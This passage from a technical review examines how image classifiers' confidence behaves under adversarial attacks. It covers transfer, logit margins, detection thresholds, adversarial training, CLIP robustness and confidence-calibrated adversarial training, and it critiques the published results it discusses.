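When the gap increases from 12 to 13, transfer rises by 40 percentage points, while the minimum confidence rises by only 0.0004. The distortion grows elevenfold from the top row to the bottom, but a typical change of one brightness level is very hard to see. Networks that detect resizing were harder to fool. For the same two designs, a change of about six levels raised transfer to only 64.4%, and distortion of that size may be visible in smooth areas.

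A larger gap didn't always increase transfer. For one pair of resizing detectors, the transfer rate never got much above 20%. For another, it fell from 85.2% at a gap of 80 to 80.4% at a gap of 100. Li, Tondi and colleagues suggest that some images had moved so far that they crossed the second network's boundary twice and were labeled correctly again.

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. They attacked one ResNet18 and tested the resulting images on copies that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained some of these networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and others with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

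| Attack | SGD: transfer | SGD: Euclidean length | Adam: transfer | Adam: Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=0$ | 3.85% | 0.178 | 3.13% | 0.141 |
| DeepFool | 5.52% | 0.413 | 3.65% | 0.283 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=30$ | 82.91% | 0.991 | 25.08% | 0.265 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 89.89% | 1.409 | 98.19% | 1.430 |

With ten classes, a logit gap of 30 makes the confidence indistinguishable from 100%. At $\kappa=30$, 83% of the images transfer between the SGD networks but only 25% between the Adam networks, so neither the confidence nor the logit gap predicts transfer rates for networks trained in different ways. Within one network, the gap does help predict transfer. On the Adam networks, the perturbations at $\kappa=30$ transfer about seven times as often as DeepFool's, and they are slightly shorter on average, so longer perturbations can't explain the difference.

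### Why confidence can level off while transfer rises

The two-class linear classifier shows how these results fit together. Its weight vector has length 3 and the photograph starts with a margin of 2. Suppose a second classifier has the same margin and the same weight length, but its weight vector lies at an angle $\theta$ to the first. A perturbation of length $s$ straight towards the first boundary lowers the second margin by $3s\cos\theta$, so it fools the second classifier when

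$$s > \frac{2}{3\cos\theta}$$

| $\cos\theta$ | Length needed | Lead of the wrong class on the first classifier | Confidence on the first classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 18 | 99.999998% |

Adversarial examples transfer between similar classifiers at perturbation sizes where confidence still varies visibly. Transfer between dissimilar classifiers needs larger perturbations, at which confidence has already levelled off, so an attack can transfer much better with no visible change in confidence. Only the perturbations in the first two rows would fit within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, which allows a Euclidean length of at most 1.74.

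The scale of the logits probably explains the difference between the two kinds of ResNet18. When logits change faster with distance, as they do when the linear classifier's weights are doubled, an image reaches the same logit gap closer to the boundary, where fewer images transfer. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 30 lengthened the perturbation by 0.81 on the SGD networks and 0.12 on the Adam networks, so the Adam networks' logits change more than six times as fast with distance.

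For nonlinear models, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, attribute transfer to similar quantities, the size of the second model's gradients and how well the two models' gradients align. They also include the variability of the first model's loss, because an attack on an irregular loss can end at a point specific to that model. They use attacks that maximise confidence within a fixed budget, noting that these are widely known to transfer better than minimum-norm attacks.

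### A larger margin at a fixed budget

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. Unlike the VGG-16 experiment, they limited the perturbation, changing no colour value by more than 16/255. An attack that minimises $-\log p_t$ raised the target's margin quickly at first, but the margin stopped growing once the target's probability was close to 1. To delay this, they divided all logits by a constant $T$ inside the attack's loss. With $T=5$, a logit gap of 10 becomes 2. If two classes compete, the target's probability in the loss is then 88%, so the attack can still lower the loss by widening the margin.

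DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, assigned 42.7% of images to the target class after 300 attack steps against ResNet-50 with the ordinary loss, and 77.8% with $T=5$. The ordinary loss had already brought ResNet-50's confidence close to 100%, so higher confidence can't account for the gain. Larger values of $T$ gave slightly lower shares, down to 72.3% at $T=100$. When the attack was run against Inception v3 instead, transfer to DenseNet-121 rose only from 1.9% to 3.3%.

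Weng and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger margin and say the ordinary loss makes gradients shrink to almost nothing. But their attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so its size shouldn't matter much. Dividing the logits by $T$ also changes the gradient's direction. The ordinary loss mainly pushes down the few logits still closest to the target's, whereas a large $T$ spreads the push over all the non-target logits. The better direction may improve both the margin and the transfer.

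More recent transfer studies mostly report success rates. The main baseline in *Everywhere Attack* (2025) is a loss that raises the target logit directly. The paper finds that attacks on VGG16 with the ordinary loss succeed on other networks only 0.2% of the time on average. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compares the success rates of that logit loss and a margin loss. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses a margin in a proof about targeted transfer. This margin is the probability an ideal classifier gives the target class minus the highest probability it gives any other class, and the proof assumes that real networks stay within a bounded average distance of that classifier. A gap between probabilities can't exceed 1, so on a real network it levels off just as confidence does.

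Comparing confidence across different attacks is even riskier. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested images made on local networks against the commercial vision services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. With VGG networks as the source, FGSM caused errors about 15 percentage points more often than PGD and about 22 points more often than DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. The low rates of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, both minimum-norm attacks, fit their low confidence. But PGD transferred less well than FGSM even though it usually produces higher confidence on the network it attacks. The study suggests that attacks transfer less well when they exploit too much detail of the source network.

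### Can extreme logits give an attack away?

If no natural photograph produces a logit of 4,000, a defender can reject any image that does. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set a threshold for each class from the top logits of its correctly classified training images:

$$\text{threshold} = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

A quarter of those logits lie below $Q_1$ and three quarters below $Q_3$. If the middle half of a class's logits runs from 10 to 14, $k=3$ gives a threshold of 26. At $k=3$ the test wrongly flagged 0.07% of genuine images on CIFAR-10 and 0.009% on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Raising $k$ to 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on ImageNet removed these false alarms, but the researchers chose those values using the test images as well as the training images.

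They then generated 500 adversarial examples for each of ten classes and recorded the highest logit reached in each class. On average, 68% of the range from zero to that maximum lay above the threshold on CIFAR-10, and 79% on ImageNet with ResNet-50. These percentages describe a range of logits, although the paper presents them as the approximate share of adversarial examples detected. With a threshold of 26 and a maximum of 130, the figure would be 80% even if the other 499 examples all stayed below 26. The test still identifies over-optimised examples, including two-class ones whose confidence is near 50%.

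Ozbulak and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about the test can evade it by limiting the logits, and they propose it only as a first filter that takes little computation. The attacker can limit the logits without visibly lowering the confidence. Since natural photographs reach a logit of 23 for "radio", an attack on ResNet-50 could stop at 20. If every other logit were 0 or lower, the confidence would still be at least 99.9998%. Limiting the top logit also doesn't limit the gap between it and the other logits, because the attacker can push those down.

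## Are adversarially trained models less confident when they are fooled?

Most of the networks so far learned only from clean photographs. Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in 2014 on a maxout network for MNIST, giving each clean digit and its FGSM version equal weight in the loss. The error rate under FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The mean confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%, compared with 97.6% without adversarial training.

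The average for the ordinary network covers nearly nine in ten digits, while the average for the adversarially trained network covers fewer than two in ten. The digits that still fool the adversarially trained network are probably the easiest to attack, and networks tend to be highly confident in their wrong answers on such images. Confidence on any given digit may therefore have fallen by more than the 16 points between the averages.

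### A maximum inside a minimum

Later work writes adversarial training as one optimisation nested inside another. In the form that Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, use, it is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum picks, for each training image, the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these worst cases. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training usually approximates it with PGD against the current weights.

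In the two-class linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution. The attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and training can change the direction or length of the weight vector in response. On clean images, a longer weight vector always lowers the loss once every example is classified correctly. On attacked images, it also makes the margin more negative for every example the attacker still flips, which raises the loss on those examples.

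Suppose that after the attack 80% of the training photographs have a margin of 1 in favour of the right class, and the other 20% have a margin of 1 in favour of the wrong class. Multiplying all the weights by $c$ gives an average loss of

$$0.8 \log(1+e^{-c}) + 0.2 \log(1+e^{c})$$

This is smallest where $1/(1+e^{-c}) = 0.8$, so at $c = \log 4$, or about 1.39. At that scale the classifier gives every attacked photograph 80% confidence, and it is right on 80% of them. Other success rates give other scales:

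| Attacked training photographs classified correctly | Best scale $c$ | Confidence under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% |
| 100% | No limit | Approaches 100% |

The more often the attack succeeds during training, the smaller the logits that minimise the loss. In this simple case the classifier ends up calibrated on attacked images and underconfident on clean ones. If the attack shifts every margin by 2 before the scaling, and the clean margins are 3 and 1, the scaled classifier labels the clean images with 98% and 80% confidence. Its mean confidence is 95%, although it gets all of them right. A deep network can change far more than the scale of its logits, but training also pushes it towards smaller logits as long as it misclassifies some of its attacked training images.

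### Seventy-one robust models and their ordinary counterparts

Grabinski and colleagues tested whether robust models are less confident. They took 71 models from RobustBench's $L_\infty$ ranking (49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet) and compared each with an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Several robust models share a counterpart. They trained the CIFAR counterparts themselves without extra data, even where the robust model had used some. The models come from the ranking as it stood by 2022, when its best CIFAR-10 model kept 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, which reduced every ordinary counterpart to 0%.

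On CIFAR-10, the robust models were less confident than ordinary networks in their wrong predictions on clean images, under PGD and under Square Attack. Judging by the scales of the bar charts in the workshop version of Grabinski and colleagues' paper, the highest overconfidence values, which belong to ordinary networks, are roughly 0.8 on clean images and under PGD, and roughly 0.7 under Square Attack. The robust models were also less confident in their correct predictions, as the linear example would suggest.

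Under PGD the ordinary networks were on average more confident when wrong than when right, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A strong attack can produce this reversal because the few images that keep their label barely keep it. Here are three invented photographs for each kind of network:

| | Clean margins | Shift | Margins after the attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3, 6, 11 | 10 | −7, −4, 1 | 99.9% wrong, 98% wrong, 73% right |
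| Robust | 1, 3, 5 | 1.5 | −0.5, 1.5, 3.5 | 62% wrong, 82% right, 97% right |

The ordinary network has larger margins than the robust network, but the attack changes them much more. Of its three answers, the ordinary network assigns the lowest confidence to the only correct one, while the robust network assigns the lowest confidence to its only wrong one.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

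If wrong predictions have lower confidence than right ones, a confidence threshold can separate them. An ROC curve plots, for every threshold, the share of right predictions above it against the share of wrong predictions above it. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and below 0.5 means wrong predictions tend to have higher confidence.

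Grabinski and colleagues give the AUC for six CIFAR-10 networks of two designs:

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, new pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
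| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, learnable activations | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

On clean images, confidence separates correct from wrong predictions slightly better in ordinary networks than in adversarially trained ones. Under PGD, the ordinary PreActResNet-18 scores 0.094, so a wrong prediction has higher confidence than a correct one about nine times in ten. Grabinski and colleagues describe Square Attack as stopping when the label flips, and it does not cause this reversal. They write that ordinary and adversarially trained networks detect errors equally well under this attack, but in these six cases the adversarially trained ones do better.

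Oddly, the robust networks' confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones better under PGD than on clean images. An attack that uses its whole budget should push some images well past the decision boundary and leave others just short of it, so the confidence of wrong and correct predictions would overlap. The result would make sense if PGD stopped at the first wrong label. One extra step adds little margin on a robust network but can add several units on an ordinary one, so the same stopping rule could leave the robust network barely wrong and the ordinary one confidently wrong. This is a guess, because Grabinski and colleagues don't say when their PGD attack stops.

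The robust models were again much less overconfident on CIFAR-10 images with fog, blur, noise and other corruptions. Their confidence also tended to be a better guide to whether a prediction was correct, except on corruptions that alter the colours, such as fog, brightness, contrast and saturation.

### How strong were the attacks?

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were more accurate under Square Attack than the robust ones. Grabinski and colleagues conclude from this that adversarially trained networks overfit to the gradient-based attacks used in training. Judging by the colour scales in the workshop version, the ordinary networks' accuracy under Square Attack was about 65% to 80%, which is suspiciously high. On ImageNet, the robust models were more accurate. The same attack with a budget of 4/255 cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 11.48%, while the robust models kept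 between 42% and 61%.

The attacks were therefore probably much weaker on the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks than they could have been. PGD also left those networks with accuracies of about 4% to 18%, whereas AutoAttack reduced all of them to zero. Grabinski and colleagues state the budget for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10. Supporting the claim of overfitting would require a stronger black-box attack.

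Weak attacks matter less for the claim about overconfidence, and may even have hidden part of the difference in confidence. A stronger attack would probably have made the ordinary networks' mistakes more confident, closer to the 100% that Hein and colleagues measured. The training recipe may also have lowered the ordinary networks' confidence. Strong weight decay tends to shrink logits, and the recipe used a weight decay of 0.01, 20 times the value Grabinski and colleagues used for some of their robust networks.

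### Pooling, activations and bounded logits

Networks shrink their internal images several times before the last layer. If a layer keeps only every second value, a fine stripe pattern can turn into a coarse one that was never in the photograph, an effect called aliasing. Frequency low cut (FLC) pooling removes the fine patterns before shrinking the image. Three of the four researchers who compared the 71 models had helped develop it.

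Grabinski and colleagues trained ten PreActResNet-18 networks with FLC pooling on FGSM examples at 8/255. These networks were highly confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones, and confidence varied little within either group. Confidence varied much more for the other robust PreActResNet-18 in the table, but that network was also trained differently, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. In a further comparison of pooling methods, all with adversarial training, FLC pooling had the highest AUC under both attacks.

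The evidence on activation functions comes from the only network in the ranking that didn't use ReLUs, which learns the shape of its activation functions during training. Its confidence stayed high on correct predictions and was much lower on wrong ones, but its AUC under PGD was only 0.012 higher than that of a ReLU network of the same size. On the corrupted images, the pooling method and the activation function each made at most a marginal difference.

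Two designs gave unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. One averages three pretrained ResNet-50s. The other normalises the features and the weights of the last layer, so that each logit depends only on the angle between two vectors. If the logits were the bare cosines of those angles, each would lie between −1 and 1, and on ten classes the confidence could never exceed

$$\frac{e}{e + 9e^{-1}} \approx 45\%$$

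In practice, designers multiply the cosines by a constant to allow higher values, so the choice of constant affects every confidence value the network produces. Grabinski and colleagues found that models of both designs were underconfident when their predictions were right and still comparatively confident when they were wrong. Low confidence on adversarial examples can therefore come from the design of the last layer as well as from adversarial training.

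### Five robust models on ImageNet

The ImageNet comparison covers three ResNet-50s, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50-2, tested on 10,000 images. Under PGD at 4/255, their accuracy ranged from 29.43% to 44.75%, and all were less overconfident than ordinary networks. Charts in the workshop version suggest that the ordinary networks' overconfidence peaked at about 0.6 on clean images, 0.8 or more under PGD and 0.5 under Square Attack.

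The WideResNet-50-2, the largest of the five models, was the most accurate under both attacks and the best at separating right from wrong predictions. The ResNet-18, the smallest, was the worst at separating them. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that larger models may separate them better, but warn that five models are too few for general conclusions. The ResNet-50 trained on single-step attacks was less accurate than the other two ResNet-50s, so the training method matters too.

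### A calibration error that doesn't add up

The same study reports the mean expected calibration error (ECE) for the CIFAR-10 networks, and the differences look enormous:

| Networks | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

An ECE of 0.67 on clean images is incompatible with the rest of the results. The ordinary counterparts in the paper's list of models have a mean clean accuracy of about 92%. If a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the ECE can't exceed the average distance between these outcomes and the confidences. The wrong predictions, 8% of the total, could contribute at most 0.08, even if the network were certain of all of them. The correct predictions would have to contribute the other 0.59, so their mean confidence could be no higher than about 35%. Yet Grabinski and colleagues report that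 ordinary networks are highly confident in all their predictions, right and wrong.

The same numbers appear in the workshop version, and both versions give only the usual definition of the ECE. The table may actually contain mean confidence on wrong predictions, mislabeled as ECE. That would fit the ordinary networks, whose overconfidence charts have the same scales as their ECE charts. It fits the robust networks less well, because a mean of 0.19 would be close to the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes. The numbers could also be the gap in the worst confidence bin instead of the average over bins. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell, so the table is not good evidence that adversarial training improves calibration.

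On CIFAR-100, the corresponding table doesn't support its caption's claim that the robust models have a significantly lower ECE throughout. The mean ECE on clean images is 0.31 for ordinary models and 0.30 for robust ones, and under PGD it is 0.22 for ordinary models and 0.23 for robust ones. Elsewhere, Grabinski and colleagues make the more careful claim that adversarially trained models aren't always better calibrated, especially on clean images, but are consistently less overconfident.

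### When training goes on too long

Adversarial training does less to keep logits small when fewer attacks succeed during training. In the linear example, the best scale rises from 1.39 to 4.60 when the classifier's accuracy on attacked training photographs rises from 80% to 99%. If the attack still flips many test photographs, the classifier gives them the wrong label with 99% confidence instead of 80%.

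Something similar happens in deep networks. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate first drops, then declines as training continues, which is called robust overfitting. Zhang and colleagues compared the network from the last pass through the CIFAR-10 training data with the one from the pass with the best robust accuracy. They attacked the training images and recorded which labels each network predicted. The last network's predictions were concentrated on the true classes, while the best network's were more spread out. The best network also behaved more similarly on training and test images.

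To measure this, Zhang and colleagues define adversarial certainty as the variance of the $K$ logits on an attacked image, averaged over $n$ images:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( z_k(x_i') - \bar{z}(x_i') \right)^2$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the mean of the image's logits. For the ten logits of the invented cat picture at the start (5, 3, 1 and seven zeros), the variance is 2.69. Doubling the logits quadruples it to 10.76. The last network had a higher adversarial certainty on its attacked training images than the best one.

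Zhang and colleagues call this overconfidence, but they measured something different from Grabinski and colleagues. Adversarial certainty ignores whether the prediction is right, and the last network was mostly right on the attacked training images. High certainty on those images becomes a problem on test images, where the attack succeeds more often.

They go further and argue that high certainty causes the loss of robustness. In their view, a network that trains only on adversarial examples it can classify with certainty is poorly prepared for the less certain ones it receives later. The linear example suggests another explanation, that fitting the training set too closely produces both the high certainty and the poor test results.

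At each training step, their method, Decrease Adversarial Certainty (DAC), first moves the weights in the direction that lowers adversarial certainty fastest. It then generates new adversarial examples against the adjusted network and trains on those. Zhang and colleagues report that DAC consistently improved robust accuracy on image benchmarks when combined with several forms of adversarial training, and that it significantly reduced robust overfitting. They also tried measuring certainty by confidence and by entropy instead of logit variance, but variance gave the most robust networks.

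These experiments are better evidence that certainty plays a causal role than the comparison of two training stages is. They don't fully isolate its effect, because the extra weight update could also help by reducing overfitting in general. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for a linear classifier on synthetic data. Within a certain range of perturbation sizes, a single training step on less certain adversarial examples gives a more robust classifier. The proof doesn't cover confidence on the examples that still fool the network.

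### CLIP under attack

More recent work applies adversarial training to CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, with no fixed list of classes. To classify a photograph, CLIP turns it into a vector and compares it with the vectors for sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog". The logit for class $k$ is the cosine of the angle between the photograph's vector and the vector for that class's sentence, divided by a temperature $\tau$. A lead of 0.05 in cosine gives a logit margin of 5 if $\tau$ is 0.01, but only 0.7 if $\tau$ is 0.07, so the temperature strongly affects the confidence.

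*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports that the original CLIP can be less uncertain on attacked images than on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 this happened under both AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack at 1/255, and other datasets showed the same trend. An attack can make the model wrong without making it uncertain, because it can easily raise a wrong class's logit well above the original class's.

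The proposed remedy, called UCAT, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on PGD examples and leaves the text encoder unchanged. It converts each cosine into a positive number, which it treats as the amount of evidence for class $k$:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\left( \frac{\cos_k + 1}{\tau'} \right), \qquad \tau' = 0.07$$

The ratios between these numbers determine the class probabilities, and their sum measures the total evidence, which the softmax discards. UCAT's loss adds a penalty to the usual classification loss on attacked images. The penalty applies when the evidence on an attacked image differs from the evidence on its clean original, either in total or in how it is divided among the classes.

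The researchers fine-tuned all the models on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and then tested them on other datasets without further training. Some results at 1/255, where the middle row is adversarial fine-tuning without the penalty, are:

| Model | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 88.03% | 2.54% | 59.15% | 0.04% |
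| Fine-tuned without the penalty | 67.56% | 37.87% | 32.89% | 17.19% |
| UCAT | 81.81% | 42.32% | 43.20% | 20.15% |

The penalty recovers much of the clean accuracy lost during adversarial fine-tuning and adds a few points of robust accuracy. Matching only the softmax probabilities of clean and attacked images helped far less, raising average clean accuracy across 16 datasets from 43.83% to about 45%, compared with 54.17% for UCAT. The scale of the logits therefore seems to carry information worth preserving under attack, although this comparison measured accuracy and not confidence.

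The researchers measured calibration under AutoAttack at 2/255. UCAT had the highest robust accuracy and a lower ECE than the existing methods. But even at 1/255, its average accuracy under AutoAttack was only 30.58%, well below the 50% at which Grabinski and colleagues consider ECE hard to interpret. The mean confidence on wrong predictions would show more directly whether UCAT makes CLIP less confident when it is wrong.

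## Can low confidence be used to reject adversarial inputs?

A classifier whose confidence drops when it is wrong can abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold $\tau$, perhaps leaving the image to a person. It can still reject a clean image that it would have labelled correctly, or accept an image that it labels wrongly. Raising the threshold reduces wrong acceptances but increases unnecessary rejections.

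Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs correctly when they are clean and wrongly after an attack, with these invented confidences:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, right label | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Attacked, wrong label | 20% | 15% | 40% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 45% | 65% | 75% | 95% |

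With $\tau$ at 60%, the classifier rejects one correct prediction, on the clean version of photograph 10, and accepts three wrong ones, on the attacked versions of photographs 8, 9 and 10. With $\tau$ at 90%, it accepts only one wrong prediction but rejects four correct ones.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, combine clean and attacked images into a single error rate:

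$$\text{error}(\tau) = \frac{\text{photographs with an accepted wrong answer}}{\text{photographs with any accepted answer}}$$

A photograph counts as an error if the classifier gives such an answer on either its clean or its attacked version. In the example, the error rate is 100% without a threshold, 30% at $\tau$ = 60% and 14% (one in seven) at $\tau$ = 90%. At $\tau$ = 60%, the classifier abstains on seven attacked photographs. The formula counts these as safe, although the attacker has stopped the classifier from answering.

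Stutz and colleagues choose the threshold using only clean images, so that the classifier accepts at least 99% of its correct predictions on them. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was 59% for an ordinary ResNet-20 and 35% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training lowers confidence in correct predictions, so it requires a lower threshold, which wrong predictions can pass with less confidence.

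### Training the network to become unsure

Ordinary adversarial training asks for the right label with full confidence on every attacked training image, up to the edge of the perturbation budget. Stutz and colleagues suspect that a network can't sensibly extend this confidence beyond the edge, so that slightly larger or different perturbations produce confident mistakes. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), asks the network to become less certain as the perturbation grows. Each training step has four parts:

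1. Leave half of the batch clean and attack the other half. For each attacked image, search for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest probability:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \max_{k \neq y} \; p_k(x+\delta)$$

2. Compute a weight that falls from 1 to 0 as the perturbation approaches the full budget:

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

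3. Mix the true label with the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. The target probability $t_k$ is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/K$ for the right class and $(1-\lambda)/K$ for every other class.

4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss over both halves:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{clean}} \log p_y(x) \; - \sum_{\text{attacked}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \log p_k(x+\delta)$$

On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.03$, slightly less than 8/255, and $\rho = 10$. With these settings the target becomes nearly uniform well before the edge of the budget:

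| Share of the budget used | $\lambda$ | Target for the right class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 41% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 0.11 | 20% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 10% | 10% |

Standard PGD lowers the probability of the right class. Against a CCAT network, it can do that by spreading probability almost evenly across the classes, but the confidence threshold then rejects the input. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker has to concentrate the probability on one wrong class, so CCAT trains against an attack that maximises confidence.

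A small example from the paper shows how the softer target can also preserve clean accuracy. The data consist of two points exactly $\epsilon$ apart, one a cat and the other a dog, and 70% of the examples are cats. Ordinary adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both points, so the best classifier it can produce predicts "cat" everywhere with 70% confidence and is wrong for 30% of the examples. CCAT's target at distance $\epsilon$ favors neither class, so the clean examples determine the labels, and the best classifier makes no errors. Real photographs of different classes are probably rarely this close together, so the example may not explain much of the difference in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

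### Error rates on CIFAR-10

Stutz and colleagues tested three ResNet-20s against a PGD attack that ran for 1,000 steps to maximise confidence. Training used equal numbers of clean and attacked images for both the adversarially trained network and the CCAT network.

| Training | Clean error: no rejection | Clean error: with rejection | Attacked error: no rejection | Attacked error: with rejection |
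|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial | 16.6% | 15.1% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| CCAT | 10.1% | 8.7% | 95.0% | 63.0% |

The CCAT network is hardly more robust than the ordinary one without rejection, but with rejection it does almost as well under attack as the adversarially trained network and makes far fewer errors on clean images. The paper's main results list CCAT's clean error with rejection as 6.7% instead of 8.7%. Ordinary training has an error of 7.4%, so the claim that CCAT does at least as well on clean images is true only if the lower figure is correct.

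CCAT is mainly meant to resist attacks that weren't used in training. To test this, Stutz and colleagues ran up to seven attacks with many restarts and kept the example with the highest confidence for each photograph. The table adds a distance measure, $L_1$, the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. In the last row, the attacker may repaint a border three pixels wide.

| Attack, with rejection | Ordinary | Adversarial | CCAT |
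|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 0.03 (used in training) | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| $L_\infty$, 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $L_2$, 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| $L_1$, 24 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| $L_0$, 10 | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Border | 96.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

CCAT roughly halves the error under the $L_2$ attack and reduces it even more under the $L_0$ attack. It gains almost nothing when the $L_\infty$ budget doubles, even though what the network learned should extend most easily to larger perturbations of the same kind. A real attacker can also choose whichever method works best on each image. Against all the unseen attacks combined in this way, CCAT's error is 94.8%, or 77.6% without the larger $L_\infty$ budget, compared with 99.2% in both cases for adversarial training. Rejecting more clean images hardly helps. A threshold that accepts only 95% of correct predictions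 reduces CCAT's error under the attack used in training from 68.4% to 66.0%.

These error rates may still be too low, because CCAT networks are hard to attack well. The best evidence comes from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When started from the clean image, the confidence-maximising attack produced an error of 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000. From a random starting point, even 2,000 steps gave only 5.2%. Combining all attacks and restarts raised the error to 39.1%, so a single short attack would have missed most of it. The error for adversarial training varied much less, from 46.2% after 200 steps to 49.9% after 1,000 and 56.0% for all attacks combined.

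### Does the attack's objective explain the high confidence?

Stutz and colleagues' histograms show that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gives high confidence on many of the attacks that succeed, but Grabinski and colleagues found robust models less overconfident than ordinary ones. The attack's objective may well explain the difference, because most of the attacks behind the histograms maximise confidence in a wrong class. Standard PGD's loss does not depend on how probability is divided among the wrong classes, whereas these attacks are designed to put as much of it as possible on a single class.

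For $L_0$ attacks, the paper reports results for both objectives on the same networks, using the AUC for distinguishing successful adversarial examples from their clean originals by confidence. For the adversarially trained ResNet-20 in the tables above, the AUC is 0.74 when the attack maximises confidence and 0.76 when it lowers the right class. For four other networks trained on attacked images, the two AUCs differ by at most 0.01. The objective therefore makes little difference there, probably because standard PGD already pushes hardest towards whichever wrong class leads. However, an AUC doesn't measure the level of confidence, and $L_\infty$ attacks could behave differently.

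On the CCAT network the objective matters a great deal:

| $L_0$ attack on CCAT | Error without rejection | Error with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the right class | 79.3% | 7.6% |
| Maximise a wrong class | 34.8% | 12.5% |

The attack that lowers confidence in the correct class rarely produces a wrong answer above the confidence threshold, but it makes the classifier abstain on about seven in ten photographs. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants to disable the classifier.

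The histograms probably show high confidence partly because they include only the most confident example per photograph. The choice of comparison explains more of the disagreement. A robust network can give high confidence on successful attacks and still be less confident than an ordinary network, whose confidence is often close to 100%. Stutz and colleagues' own $L_\infty$ results agree in direction with those of Grabinski and colleagues, with an AUC of 0.20 for the ordinary network and 0.65 for the adversarially trained one.

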